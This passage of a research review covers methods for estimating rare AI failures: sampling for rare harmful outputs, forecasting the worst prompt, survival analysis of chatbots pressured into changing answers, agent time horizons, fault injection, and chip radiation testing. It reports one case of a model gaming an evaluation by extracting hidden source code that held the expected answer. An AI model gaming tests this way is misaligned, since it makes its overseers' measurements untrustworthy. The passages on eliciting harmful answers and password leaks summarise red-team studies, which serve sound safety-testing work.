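Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates which tokens in a prompt make the target token more likely and draws them more often, treating each position separately. The other changes a prompt one token at a time, in a random walk that favours prompts that make the target more likely, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise its probability together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

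The other two methods fit a distribution to numbers the model computes internally and extrapolate into its tail, rather than searching for a prompt that triggers the target. The better of the two splits the internal state from each run into two parts, then combines parts from different runs as if they were independent. This turns 65,500 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate will be wrong if the parts are related.

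Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation in these tests. Wu and Hilton still see a need for extrapolation because some failures are too hard to find. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero for that output's probability. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

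Zero estimates were also common in the experiments, and Wu and Hilton's measure of accuracy doesn't work with them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models with a measure that needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method never did, but its estimates were generally too high, especially for those tokens.

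Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting, which approaches the target in steps. If one in ten internal states passes the first level, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, nine levels reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method, but their errors varied more from token to token. Multilevel splitting usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more is reasonable for a catastrophic failure, but an estimate that is always too high could make a developer spend money on the wrong problem.

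All these results concern artificial prompts and single tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could block it. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and real prompts are not strings of independently chosen words.

### Answers that almost never occur

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's answers to the same prompt vary by chance. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

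The team estimated these probabilities with fewer answers by sampling from an altered version of the model that was more likely to comply. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

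The brute-force estimates came from 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, the method gave a probability of five in a trillion. That estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the altered model missed the harmful answers that the original was most likely to give.

A saving of 10 to 20 times is small compared with the driving results. One difficulty is that an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose the altered model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% less likely than the original does. The answer's weight is then 1/0.95²⁰⁰, or about 28,500. If the answer is harmful, it can outweigh the rest of the sample.

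Yang and colleagues try to control this while they train a sampling model. They push the model towards the rare event, but hold it back when a few answers begin to dominate the estimate. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The easiest events to check were appearances of certain tokens. For those rarer than one in ten million, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

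On the smaller model, a typical estimate for those events was within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in a billion answers from one that occurs once in a million, which ordinary sampling can't do with a reasonable number of samples. It is still far too imprecise for a warranty.

Other groups avoid building a separate sampling model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw only from the original model and regularly shift effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes such analysis as still at an early stage, repeatedly modifies answers and favours unusual ones. Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about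 1 in 100,000 and found none.

Even a precise estimate of one prompt's failure rate is of little use for predicting another's. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

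### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation between prompts to forecast rare failures. They measure how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce that behaviour.

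The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate, for example, the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. For a prompt with probability p, Jones and colleagues define the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

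The line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The last figure corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 prompts would therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

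The total risk can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause harm. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

In their main experiments, they had a model write prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous substances, and measured the probability that Claude models would give one specific harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72%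 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

The probability of one specific answer is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller study, the team sampled many full answers to each prompt and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were again fairly accurate. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

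Jones and colleagues never forecast for a set more than a thousand times larger than their sample, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts. They also drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. Angell and colleagues later combined the forecasting method with their better estimates for individual prompts and found the resulting forecasts reliable on prompts outside the sample. But they had split their reworded requests at random, so most of the new prompts were rewordings of requests already in the sample.

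### When the sample lacks a kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the sample.

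They identify two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The true line may bend upwards beyond the sample, or the larger set may contain a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the sample lacks. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the sample contains none, its ten highest scores describe only ordinary prompts. Importance sampling has the same weakness, and a better method of fitting the line cannot fix it if the ordinary prompts hold no information about the rare ones.

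Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a larger set, measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, equivalent to reducing the typical error about eightfold. On WildChat, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

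Training can also make a model easier to forecast by making it more dangerous. When the researchers trained without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main safeguard blocks training signals that would increase a prompt's risk. Because the score covered only the first token of a reply, they also checked whether the trained models had learned to leak the password later in the reply. In 8,064 longer replies, the original version of one model leaked it 388 times and the trained version never did. The new passwords came with the same kinds of attack as in training, so the result does not show that the forecast would hold for a kind of attack the developer had never thought of.

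## How long do chatbots and agents keep working under stress?

A conversation or long task resembles a machine running on a test bench more than a single prediction does, because earlier replies, notes and mistakes affect later steps. A chatbot that gives a wrong date in its third reply may rely on that date in its tenth. The hazard rate can therefore change during a run even though the model's weights stay fixed.

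The hazard could rise or fall during a run. Errors may accumulate, as they do in software aging, until someone starts a new conversation. But an agent that chooses the right approach early may already be past the riskiest part of the task. To find out, a tester needs to know when each run fails as well as whether it fails.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for such data. It can also use runs that don't fail during the test. If a chatbot is still answering correctly when the test stops at turn eight, the analyst records a life of more than eight turns.

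### Arguing with a chatbot

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. It used MT-Consistency, a set of 700 questions in 39 academic subjects. After a model answered a question, a script challenged it up to eight times with fixed messages. One message was "Are you sure?" Others insulted the model, claimed expert knowledge, or agreed with a wrong answer as if the model had given it.

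The researchers kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct, which left 36,951 turns. A conversation failed at the first turn where the model's answer no longer matched that correct answer. If h(t) is the hazard at turn t, the chance of surviving through turn t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Of 140 test conversations, 52 survived all eight challenges. A constant hazard of about 12% per turn would produce the same share of survivors.

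Li and colleagues converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it was from the previous message. Abrupt shifts in meaning raised the hazard sharply. For GPT-4o the hazard ratio was about 4.7, the largest effect of any feature they studied.

The user never changes the subject in these conversations, though. Because the messages come from eight templates, a large shift mostly means that the user has switched from one kind of pressure to a very different kind. The statistical models included the subject, the difficulty and the length of the message, but not the type of challenge. If the most persuasive challenge is worded unlike the others, its effect would look like an effect of drift. The result is decent evidence that a sudden change in the user's approach is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about changes of topic.

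Li and colleagues also added up the shifts over each conversation and found that a larger total seemed to lengthen the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. They suggest that models adapt to a conversation that keeps shifting. A simpler explanation is that the total grows with every turn, so longer conversations have more of it. The paper's risk groups also show the opposite pattern, with a median survival of 4.2 turns in the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, compared with about eight in the low-risk group. The protective effect is unproven until someone explains this discrepancy.

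### An accelerated failure time model is not an accelerated test

Li and colleagues first tried a proportional hazards model, but a standard check showed that the effect of abrupt shifts on the hazard changed as conversations went on, which the model doesn't allow. They also fitted accelerated failure time models, which describe the lifetime T directly:

log T = μ + σε.

Here μ depends on the features of the conversation, ε is random variation, and σ sets its size. Adding a fixed amount to μ multiplies every lifetime by the same number, as in the scale-accelerated model that engineers use when they test chips in an oven. For GPT-4o, abrupt shifts multiplied the time to failure by about 0.15. Li and colleagues call 0.15 the acceleration factor, but engineers define that factor as the inverse, about 6.7.

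An accelerated failure time model is a formula for analysing lifetimes that also works on data collected without added stress, such as ordinary hospital records, whereas an accelerated life test is an experiment that deliberately raises the stress. Li and colleagues did both by fitting the model to conversations full of hostile challenges. Because every conversation contained those challenges, their factors only compare large shifts with small ones under pressure. Without a comparison group of users who simply ask their questions, the study can't show how long a chatbot stays consistent in ordinary use.

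The accelerated failure time models were slightly better at ranking which conversations would fail first, scoring up to 0.874 against 0.868 for the best proportional hazards model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their average prediction error was much lower, at about 0.18 against 0.34, but some of that advantage looks implausible. One version has an error of 0.000 at turn eight, which would require perfect predictions of which conversations had survived, in data where more than a third did. The scoring may have left out the survivors, or the conversation summaries may have revealed the outcome.

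The best practical result is a warning system that estimates the risk of failure within the next two turns. It raised an alert in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, on average 2.3 turns before the failure, and in only 19% of those that survived. About 87% of the conversations with an alert went on to fail. Because that share depends on how common failure is, it would drop to about 4% if only one conversation in 100 failed, as might happen with friendlier users.

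### Do agents have a half-life?

The most widely used measure of endurance for agents is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, and that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

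Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple rule explains METR's results. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps, each with the same small chance of a fatal mistake. Success then falls off like radioactive decay. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

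S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

Setting the success rate S(t) to 0.8 gives t = H × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32H, so an agent should complete 80% of tasks that are about a third as long as its 50% horizon, H. For 99% success, the tasks can be only about 0.0145H long, or one sixty-ninth of the horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. By Ord's rule, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks lasting 8.7 hours and 99% of tasks lasting 23 minutes.

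Measured pairs of horizons suggest that this is too generous. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. The rule predicts 44 minutes at 80%. For the older model o3, the horizons were 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR more recently judged the leading horizons likely to be 16 hours or more at 50% and three to four hours at 80%, a ratio of at most 0.25. If ratios between 0.18 and 0.25 also hold for the newest tasks, a 27-hour horizon at 50% means 80% success at roughly five to seven hours.

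Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull distributions to the same kind of data. The Weibull shape was below 1 for every model, so the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Most agents had a shape of about 0.6, and the humans who attempted the tasks had 0.37. For a Weibull with shape k, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32^(1/k). The choice of shape makes a large difference to what 27 hours implies:

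| Assumed hazard | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (shape 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling, as for agents (shape 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |
| Falling, as for humans (shape 0.37) | 1.3 hours | 1 second |

For tasks longer than the horizon, assuming a falling hazard gives a higher predicted success rate than assuming a constant one. For a 54-hour task, the predicted rate is 25% with a constant hazard and 35% with a falling hazard that has a shape of 0.6.

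The last figure in the table isn't credible, because it implies that a skilled professional is unreliable at any task longer than a second. These formulas fit the middle of the data but are unreliable at its edges. Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the curve METR uses, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

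### Why the hazard seems to fall

METR records whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. The hazard is instead estimated by comparing short tasks with long ones, which differ in more than length. A falling hazard therefore doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task.

METR's repeated runs contradict a prediction of Ord's original rule. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If every task near GPT-5's horizon had about a 50% chance of success, it would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64, and fail all six times on about one in 64. Much of what looks like bad luck during a run is therefore a fixed difference between tasks the agent can do and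 tasks it can't.

The overall hazard can also fall because tasks differ, even if the hazard within each run is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half its tasks and one hour on the rest, with a constant hazard in each group. Its overall 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, a ratio of roughly 0.24. As task length increases, a growing share of the successes comes from the easier group, so the overall hazard falls for the same reason as in the early part of the bathtub curve.

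Human time is a convenient unit, but it may also be a poor measure of exposure, because some minutes may add almost no risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose at close to a steady rate elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

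The horizons themselves also depend on how human times are measured. METR averages the times of people who succeed at a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that scales all the human times equally also leaves the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons unchanged, so it can't reconcile the results with a constant hazard.

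Horizon estimates also depend on the mix of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model was the same. Even the larger suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The definition of failure can matter even more. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If a tester counts such a run as a success, the horizon partly measures the model's skill at defeating the test.

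### Breaking things on purpose

None of METR's tasks deliberately breaks the agent's equipment, but in ordinary use, tools time out, databases return garbage, and connections drop halfway through a reply. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies faults in the messages that agents send one another, notes that many are too rare or too dependent on timing for researchers to wait for them. Error injection produces these faults on demand. Software engineers call it chaos engineering when they inject faults into whole running systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix, whose Simian Army tools deliberately caused failures in the company's own service.

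In 2026, Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues applied this approach to agents with a tool called AgentChaos. An agent program usually reaches its language model by sending requests over the internet. According to the code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the tool wraps the part of the program that handles those requests, so it can alter what passes through without changing the agent's own code. For example, it can return an error, an empty reply, or a reply cut off partway. AgentChaos offers 65 fault configurations, and its developers used it to test five agent systems with four underlying models.

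Every system tested with AgentChaos got worse, and the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points, according to the developers' list of findings. The most harmful faults were subtle ones, such as truncated replies. A program can easily detect an outright error and try again, but a truncated reply may look normal, so the agent passes it along and builds on it. Such faults were also the hardest to trace afterwards, and attempts to diagnose truncation succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

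How much a system degraded depended mainly on the software around the model. The five systems ranked in the same order of robustness whichever model they used. However, faults that persisted instead of occurring once overrode the benefit of a better design, causing degradation of up to 62%. Combining several faults in the content of replies raised the maximum to 86%. Persistent faults would be expected to have this effect if the better designs rely on retries or second checks, since a retry doesn't help when the next reply is faulty too.

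*AgentCheck* (2026) injects faults by intercepting and altering the results that tools send back to an agent. It tested five agent configurations on 12 kinds of fault and scored each kind out of ten. The configurations averaged 9.2 on both faults in running a tool and security faults, but about 4.8 on faults in data quality. Once again, the agents coped with problems that were easy to recognise but accepted bad information that looked plausible.

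In this test, however, the choice of model mattered more than the control loop around it. Gemini scored 96 out of 120 with each of two loops, while Llama scored 77 and DeepSeek 105. The two studies can both be right. Surrounding software can check whether a model's reply is empty or broken, but a well-formed database record with a wrong price will pass most such checks, so the model has to detect the error. Comparing two loops on one model isn't enough to settle whether the model or the loop matters more.

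Developers can use these results immediately to find weak points, but to predict how often an agent will fail, they also need to know how often each fault occurs in real use. Suppose an agent calls its model 50 times per task, one reply in 10,000 arrives truncated, and a truncated reply ruins the task half the time. Truncation will then ruin about one task in 400. If truncation is 100 times rarer, it will ruin about one in 40,000. Error injection can measure how often a truncated reply ruins a task, but not how often replies are truncated in real use.

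*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) pairs faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input, which shows what would have happened without the fault. Its benchmark, confusingly also named similarly as AgentChaosBench, has 275 runs covering five systems and ten types of fault. It tests whether an investigator can work out from the logs what went wrong and where, so it measures diagnosis rather than endurance.

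### The same task five times

Agents can be unreliable even without injected faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The models often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another attempt at the same task. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling problems, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

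They defined 12 measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks. Five successes or five failures in five attempts score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can therefore score differently. An agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with an 80% chance on every task scores much lower, because its five attempts at a task all succeed only about a third of the time. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that the first agent fails, but they can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

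With so few runs, the measure makes low scores look slightly better than they should. Five coin tosses, for example, score 0.2 on average, not 0. Even so, outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the 24 months in which these models came out, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

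For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy under stress by ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1. They tried three kinds of stress:

- Faults in tools, logins and connections, injected with a probability of 0.2.
- Changes to the format of tools and data, such as a different style of date.
- Five rewordings of each task that kept its meaning.

Most models scored close to the maximum on the first two. Rewording lowered scores more, and its effect varied widely between models. For example, an agent can recover from a failed login but have trouble when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

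The high scores for faults are compatible with the 50-point losses under AgentChaos because the stresses were different. A timeout or a rejected login is obvious to the agent, whereas the most harmful AgentChaos faults were silent. Scores near the maximum also mean that the test was too mild to separate the models, just as an engineer can learn little from a voltage at which no component fails. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice. They also used one surrounding program per benchmark, so their results can't show how much of an agent's robustness comes from the model.

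The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look excellent on average. On τ-bench, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Failures without a record of exposure

None of these studies has the records of ordinary use needed to turn its results into predictions. Pan and colleagues could compare Waymo with Zoox because California requires companies to report miles as well as disengagements. They found that exposure is rarely recorded for other AI systems. They used published accounts of incidents to classify causes but declined to calculate failure rates from them.

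Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much the systems were used. If agents delete the wrong file 50 times in a month, the rate is one failure in 20,000 tool calls if they made a million calls, and one in 20 million if they made a billion. News reports give the number of failures but not the number of calls. Pan and colleagues therefore want public registries that list how many systems are in use and how many task-hours or tool calls they have accumulated. Estimating a hazard that changes during a run would also require recording how far into the run each failure occurred. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so the records would need to identify the model as well.

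A few companies have started to publish figures on their own use of agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on another index into METR-style horizons, which adds error, and some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete, but these problems would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, so a sizeable part of the gap is probably real.

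## What do accelerated tests show about the chips that run the models?

The chips that run language models age and fail for physical reasons, and their owners know how many hours the chips have run, so engineers can test them much as they test other electronics. Engineers use heat to find out how long a chip lasts, and particle beams to find out how often a working chip produces an error.

### A thousand hours at 125 °C

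In a high-temperature operating life test (HTOL), engineers run chips hot and at high voltage, typically for 1,000 hours, and use the Arrhenius law to convert the result to normal temperatures. They report the failure rate in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

Xilinx's *Device Reliability Report* (2022) describes the test for a line of reprogrammable chips. Xilinx takes 77 chips from each of three production lots and runs them at 125 °C or more and the maximum supply voltage. A new manufacturing process can enter its first phase of production once the data support a failure rate of 200 FIT, and its second phase at 50 FIT. At 50 FIT, about 44 out of 100,000 chips would fail each year.

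Even zero failures would barely support the stricter limit. With the factor of 78 calculated earlier for 0.7 eV and use at 55 °C, the 231 chips accumulate the equivalent of 18 million hours of use. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 51 FIT at 60% confidence, the usual level for such calculations, and 166 FIT at 95%. If the activation energy is 0.5 eV instead, the bound at 60% confidence rises to 180 FIT. According to its *Reliability Monitor Program* (2025), AMD, which now owns Xilinx, tests 45 chips per process up to four times a year after release.

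HTOL also accelerates some kinds of wear much less than others. In electromigration, current slowly moves the metal atoms in a chip's wiring until a connection fails. Texas Instruments (2024) explains that testers normally run the clock well below its maximum speed, so the currents are generally too weak for a test of 1,000 to 2,000 hours to show that the wiring will last ten years.

### From the beam to the field

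Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere. A neutron that hits a chip can flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation, usually without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a soft error. In *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam*, Gupta, Lo and Callegari (2024) explain that Nvidia measures soft errors partly to decide how much error correction to build into a design.

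If a chip makes N errors while Φ neutrons pass through each square centimetre, its cross-section is σ = N/Φ. Multiplying σ by the natural rate at sea level, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, gives the expected errors per hour in normal use. In a beam 100 million times as intense as the natural rate, one hour of testing is equivalent to 100 million hours of normal use, or about 11,400 years on one chip or a year on 11,400 chips.

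Britain's ChipIr beamline is about ten times stronger than that. *System level testing in ChipIr* (Cazzaniga, 2019) gives its intensity as five million neutrons per square centimetre per second, about a billion times the natural level. ISIS, the research facility that runs it, says an hour in the beam is equivalent to more than 100,000 years outside it.

There is good reason to trust this acceleration factor, even though Evans distrusted factors much above 10, because each particle strike acts independently. A neutron does the same harm whether the next one arrives a second or a century later. This is the reciprocity assumption from the washing machine test, with neutrons in place of loads. Testers keep the assumption valid by making double hits rare. In *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), for example, the researchers adjusted the length of their test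 programs so that a run would probably contain only one visible error.

Field data support the assumption too. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists beam results beside error rates from chips that ran in natural radiation. For one type of 20-nanometre memory, the beam cross-section of 2.55 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit predicts 33 FIT per megabit, and the rate in natural radiation was 32. The predicted and observed rates agree to within about a factor of two in all 24 pairs listed, which is close for such a long extrapolation.

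The scaling fails when the beam damages the hardware. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes intermittent errors in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. The intense beam had damaged the memory cells, so these errors would not have occurred in normal use. ISIS's *NVIDIA uses ChipIr to reduce errors in GPU systems* (2022) reports that the researchers separated them from the genuine soft errors.

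A neutron beam also leaves out other radiation. Cazzaniga (2025) warns that results for high-energy neutrons can't predict errors from slow neutrons or from alpha particles, which come from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging. For the configuration memory in two of AMD's 28-nanometre product families, alpha particles account for 50 FIT per megabit, more than the real-time rate of 40, which excludes them.

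The effects of separate strikes may also combine if the system carries its state forward. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a small network for recognising handwritten digits, running on a reprogrammable chip. In runs of about 20 minutes, its accuracy stayed near 82%. The network kept learning during six four-hour runs, and in two of them its accuracy suddenly collapsed. The researchers suspect faults outside the memory they had altered in simulations. Damage from several strikes could also have built up in the learned weights. Four hours at ChipIr's full intensity represent roughly half a million years, so such a build-up would almost never happen in use.

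### Neural networks in the beam

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, ran image-recognition networks on two Nvidia GPUs, the K40 and the V100, in neutron beams. They kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one faulty run in 2,000 contains a second error.

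They looked for silent errors, in which the program finishes normally but its output differs from the correct one. Many of these changed some numbers in the network's last layer without changing which objects it detected. The table gives the share that did change the detections, with and without error-correcting code (ECC), the extra bits that let a memory repair a flipped bit:

| Network | GPU | ECC | Silent errors that changed the detections |
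|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | K40 | Off | 8% |
| YOLOv1 | K40 | On | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40 | Off | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40 | On | 25% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit | V100 | On | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit | V100 | On | 27% |

ECC raises the share of errors that are harmful because it mostly removes harmless ones. A flipped bit in memory typically corrupts one number or one line of a matrix, which the network can often tolerate. A strike on the circuits that schedule the work can corrupt a whole block, and ECC doesn't protect those circuits.

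How much ECC helped overall is less clear. According to the paper, it made silent errors 21% less frequent for YOLOv1. Combined with the shares in the table, that would mean ECC made harmful errors six times as common, which the researchers never suggest. The numbers make more sense if silent errors fell *to* 21% of their earlier rate. Readers can't check this because the team published only relative error rates, to protect commercial information.

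Google published absolute error rates for its Trillium chip, which it tested for use in orbit (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). The researchers ran a transformer, the type of network behind language models, while a proton beam hit the chip. The chip made one silent error per 14.4 to 20 rad (a unit of radiation dose). They expect a shielded satellite to receive about 150 rad a year, so each chip would make roughly nine silent errors a year. At one answer per second, that is about one error per three million answers. Memory errors that ECC detected but could not repair occurred once per 44 rad, which would be three to four times a year in orbit.

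The same beam was also used to test for permanent damage, which depends on the total dose. The memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, well above the 750 rad expected in five years, and one chip survived 15,000 rad without a permanent failure. That is encouraging, but testing one chip doesn't show how much chips vary.

Google's results also give a rough estimate of the rate of silent errors at sea level. The cross-section for these errors was 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip. If neutrons at sea level cause errors as readily as the protons in the test did, the rate is around 100 FIT, or one silent error per chip in about 1,100 years.

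### Simulated bit flips

Beam time is scarce, and a beam test shows the final error but not where it began. Researchers therefore often inject errors with software, by flipping bits in a running program. This method needs no beam time and lets them choose the exact location of each error, but they have to assume what a real fault looks like.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested that assumption by injecting more than 35,000 faults. Some were single flipped bits. Others replaced an entire value with a random one, or corrupted results across a group of 32 parallel threads, as a strike on the scheduling circuits might. A mixture of these faults produced harmful errors in YOLOv3 about as often as the beam did. It produced them 3.5 times as often as single bit flips did in the 16-bit version and 8.7 times as often in the 32-bit version, so testing with only bit flips would have greatly underestimated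 the rate of harmful errors.

The match with the beam results is weaker evidence than it appears because, to save time, the team injected faults only while the network processed images that had already produced harmful errors in the beam. Those images may be unusually sensitive to faults. A more faithful circuit simulation would avoid some of the guesswork, but the researchers cite an estimate of 480,000 hours to simulate one simple matrix multiplication.

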